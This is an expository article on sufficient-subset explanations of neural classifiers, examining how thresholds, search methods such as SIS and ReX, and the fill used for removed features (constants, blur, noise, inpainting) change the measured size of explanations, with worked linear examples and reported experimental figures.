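# How the removal of features affects the measured size of sufficient explanations

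## What a sufficient subset is and how its size is measured

Image and text classifiers assign each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "ladybug" or "leaf beetle" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a review. Almost all are now neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer by reading those parameters, so researchers have devised many methods for explaining single decisions. One family of methods looks for a sufficient subset, a small set of input features (pixels, patches or words) that preserves the classifier's decision when all other features are removed. If 2,000 pixels on a beetle's wing case are enough for the classifier to answer "ladybug", those pixels count as an explanation of the answer. The size of this explanation is 2,000 pixels, or about 4% of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

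The whole input is always sufficient but explains nothing. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) reports a broad consensus that smaller subsets are more informative. Size can also be used to measure the classifier, and *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) uses it to compare how much of a photograph different image models need. Both uses treat size as a property of the classifier and the input, but it also depends on how features are removed, because a trained network needs some value in every position, including those that are supposed to be empty.

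### Notation and two tests of sufficiency

Let f be the classifier, x an input with p features, and S the set of positions to keep. The masked input, written (x_S; z), has the original value x_i at each position i in S and the fill value z_i at every other position. The mask specifies which positions are in S, but not their values. Explanation size is the number of positions in S, or that number divided by p.

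The experimenter chooses what counts as one feature, and this choice affects the result. A method that keeps or removes square patches can at best find the smallest sufficient combination of patches. Kelly and colleagues point out that this combination is likely to include pixels the classifier did not need.

Researchers check sufficiency in two ways. Under a class test, S is sufficient if (x_S; z) and x have the same top class. Under a threshold test, S is sufficient if f(x_S; z) ≥ τ, where f is now the probability of the class being explained and τ is the confidence threshold. The threshold may be a fixed number or a share of the original score. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, set it at 0.7 for images of handwritten digits. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) requires 90% of the score on the intact image, with everything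 outside the subset blurred.

Either test can accept a subset that the other rejects. With 1,000 classes, a class can in principle rank first with a probability barely above 0.001, so a class test may accept subsets on which the classifier is close to guessing. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph of a washbasin that a network labels correctly with confidence 0.6. A very small set of pixels keeps the label, but at confidence 0.04. A relative threshold can accept a subset that changes the label. If the full image scores only 0.3, a 90% threshold accepts any subset that scores at least 0.27, even if another class now scores 0.6. Requiring a score above 0.5 rules this out.

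The measured size of a sufficient subset can depend heavily on the standard it must meet. With one search method, Kelly and Chockler needed about 4% of the image on average to pass the class test, and about 53% to reproduce the original confidence with a subset whose removal also changes the class. Because of that added requirement, the second figure overstates how much of the image is needed to reproduce the confidence alone.

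### Two kinds of minimality

"Minimal" has two meanings in this literature. A cardinally minimal subset has the fewest features of any sufficient subset, while a subset-minimal one contains no smaller sufficient subset. Suppose a classifier labels a review "positive" exactly when it contains "superb" or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, {superb} and {not, bad} are both subset-minimal, because removing any word from either makes it insufficient, but only {superb} is cardinally minimal.

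A sufficient subset that is minimal in the weaker sense can be much larger than the smallest one. Bassan and colleagues measured the difference on neural additive models, which add up the outputs of one small network per feature and are simple enough for the true minimum to be computed. On a breast cancer dataset, the smallest sufficient subsets had 4.00 features on average, while a standard greedy search that tried to drop features in a fixed listing order stopped at 16.58. On a credit dataset, the true minimum was 3.76, and the greedy search stopped at 12.42 in listing order and at 3.82 in an order based on the model's sensitivity to each feature. All the subsets found by the greedy search were minimal in the weaker sense.

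Computing the smallest sufficient subset is infeasible for ordinary networks. When sufficiency must hold for a whole range of fills, the number of checks needed to find it grows exponentially with p in the worst case, and each check is NP-hard. The sizes that heuristic searches report for photographs are therefore upper bounds on the minimum, and how close they are to it is unknown.

With a single fixed fill, a sufficient subset S may contain a smaller sufficient subset even if removing any one feature of S changes the decision. This is possible because adding features to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient, as happens in image classifiers. Kelly and Chockler took a set of pixels sufficient for "ladybug" and restored at most 20 more pixels of the same photograph. The network then changed its answer to "adolescent newt", although it labels the complete photograph "ladybug".

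### The SIS procedure

Carter and colleagues introduced Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a three-step search that queries f on masked inputs and needs no access to the network's internals. They fill each masked feature with its average value, which they preferred after trying several other fills.

1. Backward selection. Start with all p features in place. Try filling each one separately, and remove for good the feature whose loss leaves f highest. Repeat on the features that remain until none are left, and record the order of removal.
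2. Rebuilding. Start from the completely filled input and put features back in reverse order, the last one removed going in first, until f reaches τ. The restored features form the subset.
3. Repetition. Leave that subset filled and run the first two steps on the other features. Stop when the features still available no longer reach τ together.

The output is a collection of disjoint subsets, each sufficient alone. Filling all of them at once takes f below τ.

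Backward selection continues until no features are left, even after f drops below τ, because f can rise back above τ. Carter and colleagues show this on an image of a handwritten 9. Stopping when the probability first dropped below 0.7 would have given an unnecessarily large subset. Later removals raised the probability again, and the search found a smaller subset with a probability of 0.704.

One backward pass over p features takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 queries, or 307,720 for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels and about 1.26 billion for a photograph of 224 by 224. For larger images, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses a faster variant, Batched Gradient SIS, which ranks pixels by the gradient of the output and removes many at a time. Its subsets are still sufficient but may be larger than those of the original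 search.

Proposition 1 of the SIS paper guarantees that removing any single feature from a returned subset S makes f fall below τ, and that no smaller subset tried in the backward pass was sufficient. The first guarantee holds because backward selection always makes the least damaging removal. If S could have lost a feature with f staying at or above τ, backward selection would have gone from S to a smaller sufficient subset, and the rebuilding step would have reached that subset first and stopped there.

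Carter and colleagues begin by asking for a subset of minimal cardinality, and the proposition does not deliver one. The pass tries about p²/2 subsets out of 2^p, and an early removal can close off the best of them. Take three features, a threshold of 0.7 and the following outputs:

| Features kept | f |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.95 |
| b, c | 0.90 |
| a, c | 0.80 |
| a, b | 0.80 |
| a | 0.75 |
| b | 0.40 |
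| c | 0.30 |
| none | 0.10 |

Backward selection removes a first, because removing it lowers the score least, then c, then b. Rebuilding restores b (0.40) and then c (0.90), and returns {b, c}. Both guarantees hold, but {a} would also have been sufficient, and the pass never tests it.

In this example the repetition step happens to recover {a} as a second subset, but it cannot recover a subset that shares a feature with one already found. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule-based model that scores the taste of a beer from the review "Tastes good, refreshing." Both {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing} are sufficient for its score. SIS would return only one of them, because "Tastes" is no longer available once it has found the first.

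### Why a network cannot receive nothing

A photograph enters a network as a fixed grid of numbers. The first layer needs a number in every cell, and no value is reserved for a missing pixel. Even zero represents a colour, which is black in some software and close to the average colour of the training images in software that first centres the pixel values. A word can be deleted from a text, but the result is a different sentence rather than the same sentence with a gap in it.

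A half-masked photograph has flat areas and sharp borders that ordinary photographs lack, whatever the fill. It is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the classifier's training data, so training never tested or shaped the classifier's output for it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to rate the sentiment of single words, then explains its ratings by replacing the word with a special mask token that never occurred in the sentiment data. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for that token, which the random starting weights and other settings of the training run will largely determine.

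Hase and colleagues argue that when masking lowers the confidence of a single frozen classifier, the cause is clearly the replacement of the features. They therefore reject the usual complaint that masking leaves the cause unclear. Their own objection is that readers take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, when part of it reflects chance factors in training.

The distortion can make an explanation larger or smaller. The subset grows when the fill pushes the classifier away from the original class, because the search must restore more features, and shrinks when the fill supports that class. The outline of the kept region can also shrink the subset. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) warn in *RISE* that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas may be classified as "balloon". In the extreme case where the completely filled input already passes the test, SIS returns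 no subset, while under the definition that Kelly and Chockler use, the explanation is the empty set, with size zero.

### Four things that move a reported size

The reported size of a sufficient subset depends on the model, the search method, the threshold τ and how features are removed. Raising τ can never make the smallest sufficient subset smaller, because any subset that reaches the higher threshold also reaches the lower one.

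The search method alone can double or triple the measured size. On beer reviews, Carter and colleagues replaced the backward selection in SIS with feature rankings from either LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, or integrated gradients, and kept the rebuilding step the same. The median subset took up 3.9% of the text with SIS, 7.2% with the LIME ranking and 7.7% with the integrated gradients ranking. On photographs, with zero as the fill, Kelly and Chockler found average sizes of about 4% with ReX, which ranks pixels by testing combinations of ever smaller image regions, and about 14% with LIME.

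The broadest comparison across models is by Kelly and colleagues, who ran ReX on 15 ImageNet classifiers with the same settings, a zero fill and a class test. The average sufficient subset ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNext model to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. Because the experiment used only one fill, it cannot show whether a model with large subsets needs that much of the image or is disturbed by the zeros. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small subsets may indicate overfitting, but they also say that virtually every masked image in the search is out of distribution, and that the Inception models may handle such images less well. They add that other fills might affect the models differently.

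The removal method is thus part of the measurement even when a study uses only one. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) analysed 26 explanation methods and treat removal as a separate choice from the model behaviour under study and the way a method summarises its results. Some of the methods insert zeros or other default values, while others blur the image, generate plausible content, average over many possible values, or train new models that work with missing features. Any of these could be combined with any search and any threshold.

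The same choice affects two common scores for feature rankings. An insertion test adds features to an empty input in order of claimed importance, and a deletion test removes them from the full input in that order. Each test plots the probability of the class as the features change, and the score is the area under this curve. For a good ranking, the area should be large for insertion and small for deletion.

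Insertion closely resembles a sufficiency test because the point where its curve first reaches τ is the size of a sufficient subset. Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed the insertion and deletion tests, chose a heavily blurred copy as the "empty" image for insertion and a constant value for deletion. They noted that starting from the blurred copy raised the insertion scores of all the methods they compared.

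## Constant fills: zero, black and the average value

The simplest way to remove a feature is to overwrite it with a constant. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives black for images and a zero vector for words as the common choices, and describes both as substitutes for an input that carries no information. However, a classifier still assigns some score to an all-black image, and the kept features change the score from that starting point. For a linear classifier, we can calculate the effect on explanation size exactly.

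### The linear case

Let the score be s(x) = β·x + b, where β_i is the weight of feature i and b is a constant, and let the classifier answer "yes" when s(x) ≥ 0. In a masked input, each kept feature contributes β_i x_i and each removed feature β_i z_i. Rearranging the sum gives

s(x_S; z) = s(z) + Σ_{i∈S} β_i(x_i − z_i).

The first term is the score of the fill alone. Each kept feature then adds its weight times the difference between its own value and the fill value. If the fill alone scores below zero, S is sufficient for "yes" exactly when

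Σ_{i∈S} β_i(x_i − z_i) ≥ −s(z).

The smallest sufficient subset therefore consists of the features with the largest contributions, added from largest to smallest until they close the gap. Carter and colleagues show that SIS finds this subset when the score is linear, so the weaknesses of greedy search do not affect the result here.

This example has five features with weights β = (3, 2, 1, 1, 1), a constant b = −4, and an input x in which every feature is 1. The full input scores 4, so the answer is "yes". The table uses the same fill value in all five positions.

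| Fill value | Score of the fill alone | Contribution of each feature if kept | Size of the smallest sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 2.25, 1.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 | −4 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | −8 | 4.5, 3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 3 |

The model and the input are the same in every row. Lowering the fill widens the gap and raises every contribution, and the smallest sufficient subset grows. The full input scores 4, so it can lose 4 points before the answer changes, whatever the fill. Removing feature i lowers the score by β_i(x_i − z_i), which increases as the fill z_i decreases. With a fill of 0, removing any of the last three features lowers the score by one point, so all three can be removed. With a fill of −0.5, each removal lowers it by 1.5 points, so only two can be removed. Below −1 only one can be removed, and below −3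 none can, so the smallest sufficient subset is the whole input.

With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the difference between the target class's score and each other class's score, because the difference between two linear scores is also linear. A fill can put the target's score above one class's score and below another's, and the kept features must make the target's score the highest.

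The formula also explains why scores for feature rankings depend on the fill. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a deletion test on a linear model, a zero fill favours methods that rank features by β_i x_i. If the test instead adds uniform noise to each feature, the original value cancels out of x_i − z_i, and the best methods rank features by their weights alone.

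### Fills that lean towards a class

With two classes and a class test, every fill favours one class unless it lies exactly on the boundary. In the example, a fill of 0 scores −4, so the classifier labels it "no". Every input labelled "no" then has an explanation of size zero, and every input labelled "yes" needs at least one feature. If a study compared the average explanation sizes of the two classes, the difference would largely reflect the choice of fill.

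When the fill alone reaches the threshold, SIS returns nothing. Carter and colleagues defend this by arguing that a decision reached even for the average input is a sort of default, so it is hard to say what about the particular input is responsible. They are interested in atypical decisions. For beer reviews rated from 0 to 1, they explain only predictions of at least 0.85 or at most 0.45, so a fill with a prediction between those values meets neither threshold. Their argument is reasonable for a fill that resembles a typical input, but an all-black photograph does not.

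It is less clear how strongly image classifiers favour one class when the input is blank. Picard and colleagues hold that an image made only of fill should give nearly equal scores to all classes, but they found that the model confidently predicted a class for most of the fills they checked. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) reports nearly equal probabilities for all classes on solid-coloured images. The two findings may be compatible, because Picard and colleagues used noise and scrambled image content as well as solid colours.

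Even a constant fill affects the measured size of an explanation. Chanchal and colleagues note that an inserted patch easily changes the top class on a plain background, so a class test can accept a very small subset on a solid fill. A threshold test does not favor small subsets in this way.

### Features that match the fill

A feature whose value equals the fill contributes β_i(x_i − z_i) = 0, so it cannot help close the gap. For any classifier, a minimal subset excludes such a feature, because keeping it and removing it produce the same masked input.

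Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use integrated gradients to demonstrate the problem in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. The method's formula for the importance of a feature includes the factor x_i − z_i, which is zero for black pixels when the reference colour is black. Black pixels therefore get no importance even when they make up the object, as they do in a photograph of a killer whale. A search for a sufficient subset with a black fill has the same problem. It could return the pale patches and the water around the whale but none of the black skin, which would still appear in the masked input without adding to the size of the explanation.

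The feature with the largest weight can drop out of the smallest subset in this way. Suppose that in the five-feature example the first feature is 1 in almost every input and the others are usually 0, so the average fill is roughly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The fill alone now scores −1, and adding any one of the other four features is enough to reach the threshold. With zeros everywhere, the smallest subset was the first two features. With the average fill, it is a single feature, which cannot be the first, although the first feature still supplies three of the eight points that the input adds to b.

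The fill can also support the class more than the original value does. Then β_i(x_i − z_i) is negative, and removing the feature raises the score. Carter and colleagues prove that SIS never selects such features from a linear model. They give a similar result for a classifier that measures how close certain features are to a fixed pattern c. If the threshold equals the score of the full input, SIS returns exactly those pattern features whose original value is closer to the pattern than the fill is (|x_i − c_i| < |z_i − c_i|). For example, if the pattern value is 1, a pixel of 0.8 is part of the explanation when the fill is 0.5, but not when it is 0.9.

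In tables of measurements, a constant such as zero can represent an extreme condition. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor way to represent a missing measurement. If zero were used as the fill, few features or none would easily be enough to produce a "high risk" prediction, while an explanation of "low risk" would probably always have to include the patient's blood sugar.

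Whichever constant is chosen, pixels that already have that value don't change when they are removed. Sturmfels and colleagues consider replacing each pixel with the permitted value furthest from it, so that no pixel can match its fill. On a scale from 0 to 1, this turns bright pixels black and dark pixels white, so the "removed" region in effect becomes a two-tone negative of itself. The researchers point out that such a fill contains a lot of information about the original image.

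### When zero is the average and when it is the background

Whether a zero fill is black or the average colour depends on how the software scales its inputs. Many image classifiers receive each pixel value x as (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its colour channel over the training images. The average colour becomes 0 on this scale, so a zero fill is a mean fill. Black becomes −μ/σ, which is roughly −2 with the usual constants for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

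Other software scales pixels from −1 to 1. Zero is then the grey halfway between black and white, which is slightly lighter than the average ImageNet pixel. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) uses this scale for photographs and treats mean imputation and zero-masking as the same fill. This approximation is close enough for most purposes, but the two fills are identical only if the scaling centres each feature on its own mean.

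Carter and colleagues scale the pixels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 0 to 1 without centring them, so zero is black, the real background of the images. A digit with some of its strokes set to zero looks unfinished, so it is probably less far out of distribution than a photograph with parts removed.

The drawback of a zero fill is that blank pixels can never belong to the explanation, although they are often evidence. A 5 differs from a 6 partly in the gap at its lower left, and a zero fill keeps that gap even when its pixels are removed. A fill with the average of each pixel position would put some grey there. Restoring the original black could then raise the probability of "5", so those blank pixels could enter the subset. A size measured with zeros on MNIST therefore includes only ink pixels, while a size measured with averages may include blank pixels too.

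For DNA sequences, the average has an established meaning. Carter and colleagues encode each of the four bases as a 1 in one of four positions. They replace a removed base with 0.25 in all four, which is also the standard code for a base that the sequencing machine could not read. However, the networks were not trained on this code for missing data, because they had dropped all sequences with unreadable bases from the dataset.

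### The comparison behind the choice of the mean in SIS

Carter and colleagues tested several fills on the network that predicts aroma ratings from beer reviews. They picked a training review and one of its words at random, replaced the word, and recorded how much the predicted rating changed. They did this 10,000 times with the average word vector, and with a word drawn at random in proportion to its frequency in the training reviews. The average change was about −0.0007 with either fill, and the standard deviations were 0.013 for the average vector and 0.018 for random words.

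A vector of zeros, the vector of the padding token that fills up short reviews, and deleting the word all changed the predictions more than the mean did. Carter and colleagues concluded that these alternatives were more informative to the model than the mean, and being informative is undesirable in a fill. They preferred the mean to random words because sampling takes more computation and gives different results from run to run.

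For a linear model, the agreement between means and random draws follows from the formula, since the average of β_i z_i over many draws is β_i times the average of z_i. Finding roughly the same in a neural network is informative, but the test replaced only one word in an otherwise intact review, while in an actual search the fill replaces almost the whole text. If the effects of single words simply added up, an average shift of 0.0007 per word would come to 0.07 over a hundred words. The test also measured changes in predictions, not the sizes of subsets. It therefore supports the mean as a mild replacement for a single word, but does not show how neutral a review made almost entirely of averages would be.

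### Measured sizes under four constants

Chanchal and colleagues provide the most direct measurements. They mainly study a method that switches off parts of a network so that no fill is needed, but for comparison they also measured sufficient subsets with four constant fills: the minimum, the maximum, zero and the average. They used three image networks and 150 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph that the ReX search kept. The first figure in each cell is for subsets that had to keep the class and 90% of the original confidence, and the second is for subsets that only had to keep the class.

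| Fill | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNetY-12GF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 20.27% / 5.76% | 18.29% / 9.66% | 10.16% / 3.66% |
| Maximum | 21.84% / 6.97% | 18.54% / 10.25% | 9.68% / 3.33% |
| Zero | 10.97% / 2.91% | 17.40% / 9.31% | 6.29% / 1.83% |
| Average | 13.04% / 3.54% | 17.35% / 9.28% | 6.70% / 2.17% |

For ResNet-50, changing the constant from zero to the maximum doubles the measured size at the 90% threshold. For EfficientNet-V2, the largest and smallest sizes at that threshold differ by only about 7%. Zero and the average give similar results throughout, as expected if the images are normalised and both fills are mid-range colours. The larger subsets for the two extreme values are consistent with the linear account, in which removing a feature can lower the model's score more when the fill is further from the original value. Harsh borders around the kept pixels could also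 make the subsets larger, and these figures do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The choice of fill changes the measured size even when it does not affect how pixels are ranked. Chanchal and colleagues also ranked pixels with Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients on the intact image and so gives the same ranking for all four constants. The subsets for ResNet-50 still grew from 27.54% with zeros to 51.41% with the maximum. When LIME supplied the ranking, even EfficientNet-V2 ranged from 18.44% to 31.30%, so its stability under ReX does not depend on the network alone.

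The minimum and maximum fill values can give different results. On PASCAL-VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs, ResNet-50 needed 13.26% of the image when the fill was the minimum, 5.92% when it was the maximum, and about 4.5% when it was either zero or the average. A correction factor calculated on one dataset would fail on another.

The fill can also reverse a comparison between models. At the 90% threshold on ImageNet, ResNet-50 appears to need much less of the image than EfficientNet-V2 when the rest is filled with zeros, but more when it is filled with the minimum or maximum value. Under the class test, ResNet-50 has the smaller subsets with all four fills. These results show that a ranking of models by subset size can depend on the fill, but they do not overturn the ranking of 15 classifiers by Kelly and colleagues, who used a class test.

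Subsets found with different constants also contain different pixels. Chanchal and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice score, which is 0 for two sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. On ImageNet, the average score between subsets found by ReX with different constants was 0.50 for ResNet-50, 0.56 for RegNetY-12GF and 0.65 for EfficientNet-V2. For one photograph of a platypus, EfficientNet-V2 labelled the subsets found with all four constants "platypus", although none of them included any part of the animal.

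To see whether any constant was the safest choice, Chanchal and colleagues pasted each subset onto 100 solid-coloured backgrounds and counted how often the predicted class stayed the same. No constant was consistently best for a given model or dataset. A zero fill doesn't always give small subsets either. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trained networks to output their own sufficient subsets. These averaged 50.8% of a small colour image when zeros replaced the other pixels, and 12.99% when the other pixels could change only slightly.

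## Blurred, noisy and generated fills

Some methods compute the fill from the photograph instead of using a constant fill, either by blurring the removed region or by having a generative model repaint it from the remaining pixels. The result looks more natural than a grey patch, so it should disturb the classifier less. But the fill can carry information about the removed pixels, and this information is not counted in the size of the explanation.

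### Blending an image with its fill

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let the mask take any value m(u) between 0 and 1 at pixel u, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. With a constant or noise as the fill, the classifier receives

m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·z(u),

where z(u) is either an average colour or a separate draw of Gaussian noise for each pixel. For blur, each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the mask sets how wide the neighbourhood is. A fully removed pixel gets a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and a kept pixel gets none. (The printed formula makes the width 10·m(u), which would blur the kept pixels instead. A width of 10·(1 − m(u)) agrees with the other two fills.)

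Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by gradient descent. In their "preservation game", they minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f, where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all mask values, f is the class score of the masked input, and λ is the penalty for keeping a pixel. This sum is a soft measure of explanation size, in which 1,000 half-kept pixels count the same as 500 fully kept ones. There is no threshold τ, so the size depends on λ as well as on the fill. In the "deletion game", they look for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score. Most of their experiments use this game with blur.

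Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur because the search tends to find masks that rely on quirks of the network. In one image, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it drew sharp patterns in the sky instead of deleting the pole. Constant and noise fills allow such artefacts more easily than blur because they create sharp colour contrasts. As a further precaution, they shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels, penalised ragged masks and optimised a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells. Smooth masks, like square patches, limit how small a sufficient subset can be.

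### What a blur leaves behind

A Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern by exp(−2π²σ²/P²), where P is the width in pixels of one full cycle of the stripes. With σ = 10, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast, those that repeat every 50 pixels keep 45%, and those that repeat every 100 pixels keep 82%. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this blur removes the texture of fur and feathers but keeps the colour and rough shape of a large animal.

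Covert and colleagues make the same point about large objects such as mountains. Their formal criterion for removal is that the model, with the other features removed, must give the same output for any two inputs that agree on the kept features. Blur fails this criterion because two photographs that differ only in the removed region usually have different blurred copies.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and measured how often an Inception-v3 network still identified the species. The network was correct for 92.3% of the intact photographs. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% with a blurred copy of the bird in the hole, 13.3% with a grey fill, 8.9% with a fill from a generative model and 4.4% with noise. Some of these correct answers may come from the background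 or, with a grey fill, from the outline of the hole. The low figure for noise is ambiguous, because noise can cause errors itself as well as hide the bird.

Agarwal and Nguyen also blurred 2,000 photographs completely, again with a standard deviation of 10. The average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among 1,000 classes. A search for a sufficient subset that starts from such an image can therefore reach τ by restoring only a few sharp details, such as an eye or the texture of a wing, because the blurred remainder supplies the colour and shape.

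Filling each region with its own colour can leak information in the same way. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring the segments of an image. Filling each segment with its average colour hid less from the classifier than filling all segments with any single colour. The gap grew as the segments became smaller, since many small segments in their average colours together resemble the original photograph.

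### The average over plausible completions

Covert and colleagues describe a form of removal that needs no arbitrary fill. The model's output for the kept features alone is

F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the average of f over all complete inputs X that share the kept values x_S, each weighted by how probable it is given those values. If the kept pixels show a car's bonnet, the average runs over the cars and streets that could plausibly surround it. The formula averages the classifier's outputs and not the images, which would blend red and blue cars into a purple smear.

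Nobody can compute this average exactly for photographs, because it requires the probability of every possible completion, but a generative model can supply samples. An inpainter, a generative model that fills holes in images, takes the kept pixels and the mask and returns one plausible completion. A language model can do the same for text by suggesting replacement words. Noisy linear imputation, a similar method that takes less computation, computes each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise.

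Using a single completion per subset adds another error. Suppose a search tries 100 subsets, and each would reach τ in only 5% of its completions. With one independent draw per subset, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 99%. The search then reports a subset that is too small, so a careful test would draw fresh completions for the subset the search returns.

Generated fills are also slow. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter takes 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, so the 1.26 billion queries of one full SIS pass over a photograph would take about eight years. Generated fills are therefore practical only with gradient-based searches or large patches.

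Even an exact average would change the meaning of explanation size. The earlier linear model has weights 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and constant −4, and every feature of the input is 1. For a linear score, averaging the outputs is the same as filling each removed feature with its expected value given the kept features. If the first two features are always equal in the data, and the others average zero whatever the first two are, keeping only the second feature implies that the first is also 1, so the score is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. The second feature is now sufficient alone, although it scores −2 with a zero fill. The increase of 3 comes from the first feature, which is outside the subset. A feature that the classifier ignores could even be sufficient alone, if it predicts the features that the classifier uses.

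The average can also enlarge the subset. If the data made −1 the expected value in every missing position, the smallest sufficient subset would have three features, compared with two under a zero fill. A size measured this way depends on both the classifier and regularities in the data, so readers who attribute it to the classifier alone will be misled, whether the average shrinks the subset or enlarges it.

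### Searches with an inpainter

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduces FIDO, a search method based on this idea. FIDO looks for the smallest region that keeps the class score high after a generative model has filled in the rest. It learns a probability of keeping each pixel by drawing many masks from these probabilities, filling the gaps in each and adjusting the probabilities by gradient descent. This takes about a minute per image.

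Chang and colleagues ran the search on ResNet, a standard image network, with six fills. Three did not depend on the kept pixels: the average colour, a blurred copy and random colours. The rest were a local average of the surrounding pixels, a variational autoencoder (an older kind of generative model) and CA-GAN, an inpainter that borrows texture from elsewhere in the image. To compare the results, they drew the smallest box around the selected pixels, cropped the photograph to it, enlarged the crop and classified it. The saliency metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (with shares below 5% counted as 5%) minus the logarithm of the class probability, so a low value means that the class probability stays high in a small crop. The localisation error is the share of images in which the box does not match the hand-drawn object box.

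| Fill during the search | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blurred copy | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Local average | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| CA-GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

With the average colour, the box's share of the image was typically 2.3 times the class probability. With CA-GAN, the two were about equal. This comparison is useful because a crop contains no fill, so the generator cannot help the classifier during the test. However, the box must include every selected pixel, and the average colour, blur and random colours all tended to select stray pixels outside the object. CA-GAN's lower ratio may therefore be due more to fewer stray pixels than to smaller subsets. Its high localisation error is consistent with small regions, since people draw boxes around whole objects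 and the search often keeps only a part.

Agarwal and Nguyen found a likely reason for the stray pixels. They slid a 53-by-53-pixel patch over 1,000 photographs and measured its effect only at positions outside the object's box. A grey patch changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted one by 0.04. The grey patch thus makes the background look more important than it is. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out parts of the background cut the probability from 0.832 to 0.003 with the car still present. A search with a grey fill would have to restore some of that background to reach τ, so the fill itself would enlarge the subset.

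### When the generator repaints the object

An inpainter normally fills a hole in a photograph by extending the surroundings into it. But a search for a sufficient subset keeps only a small part of the object, so the inpainter has to generate almost everything else. Agarwal and Nguyen tested an inpainter on 50 bird photographs. It produced realistic scenery when they removed the bird, but pasted feathers and beaks into the background when they kept only the bird.

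Their inpainter was CA-GAN, which Chang and colleagues also used. Some of the compact regions that FIDO found may therefore have scored highly because the fill contained copies of the object. The cropping test partly guards against this by discarding the generated pixels, but it classifies a whole rectangle and so restores original pixels that the search had removed.

Chang and colleagues favoured searching for a region to keep over searching for one to delete, because a deletion search can succeed by pushing the image towards any of the 999 other classes, which is easy to do with meaningless patterns. Agarwal and Nguyen favoured deletion because it matches the inpainter's training. Their deletion search had a localisation error of 24.0%, against 27.9% for FIDO in their runs, and also did better in the deletion test (0.131 against 0.164, where lower is better). These results support inpainting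 for deletion but not for sufficiency, because deleting pixels cannot show whether those pixels would be enough on their own.

A generator can also make a sufficient subset too large. If the search keeps only a bird's head and the inpainter replaces the body with leaves, the classifier may score the image lower than one with the head beside a neutral patch. The search must then restore part of the body so that the generator doesn't paint over it. Whether subsets tend to come out too small or too large depends on how much of the object they show and on what the generator learned from its training images.

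Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a deletion test removes the snow, the inpainter paints it back. If the test removes the dog, the inpainter replaces it with more snow, and the evidence for "husky" grows. In a search for a sufficient subset, a narrow strip of snow could be enough, because the inpainter would extend it over the whole picture. The search would correctly show that the classifier relies on snow, but the measured size of the explanation would be far too small.

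### The trade-off between removal and naturalness

Picard and colleagues carried out the broadest test of fills. They generated more than 20,000 explanations for two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. More than 15 attribution methods, which score the importance of each pixel, supplied the rankings, and 11 fills replaced the pixels in insertion and deletion tests:

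- a value of zero, the average colour of the dataset, its median colour, the average colour of the image, or a random colour
- uniform noise or Gaussian noise
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- the image after scrambling either the strengths or the positions of the wave patterns that compose it

For the ResNet, the deletion test's rankings of the methods varied greatly with the fill, while the insertion test's rankings stayed similar. For the ViT, the insertion rankings also varied somewhat.

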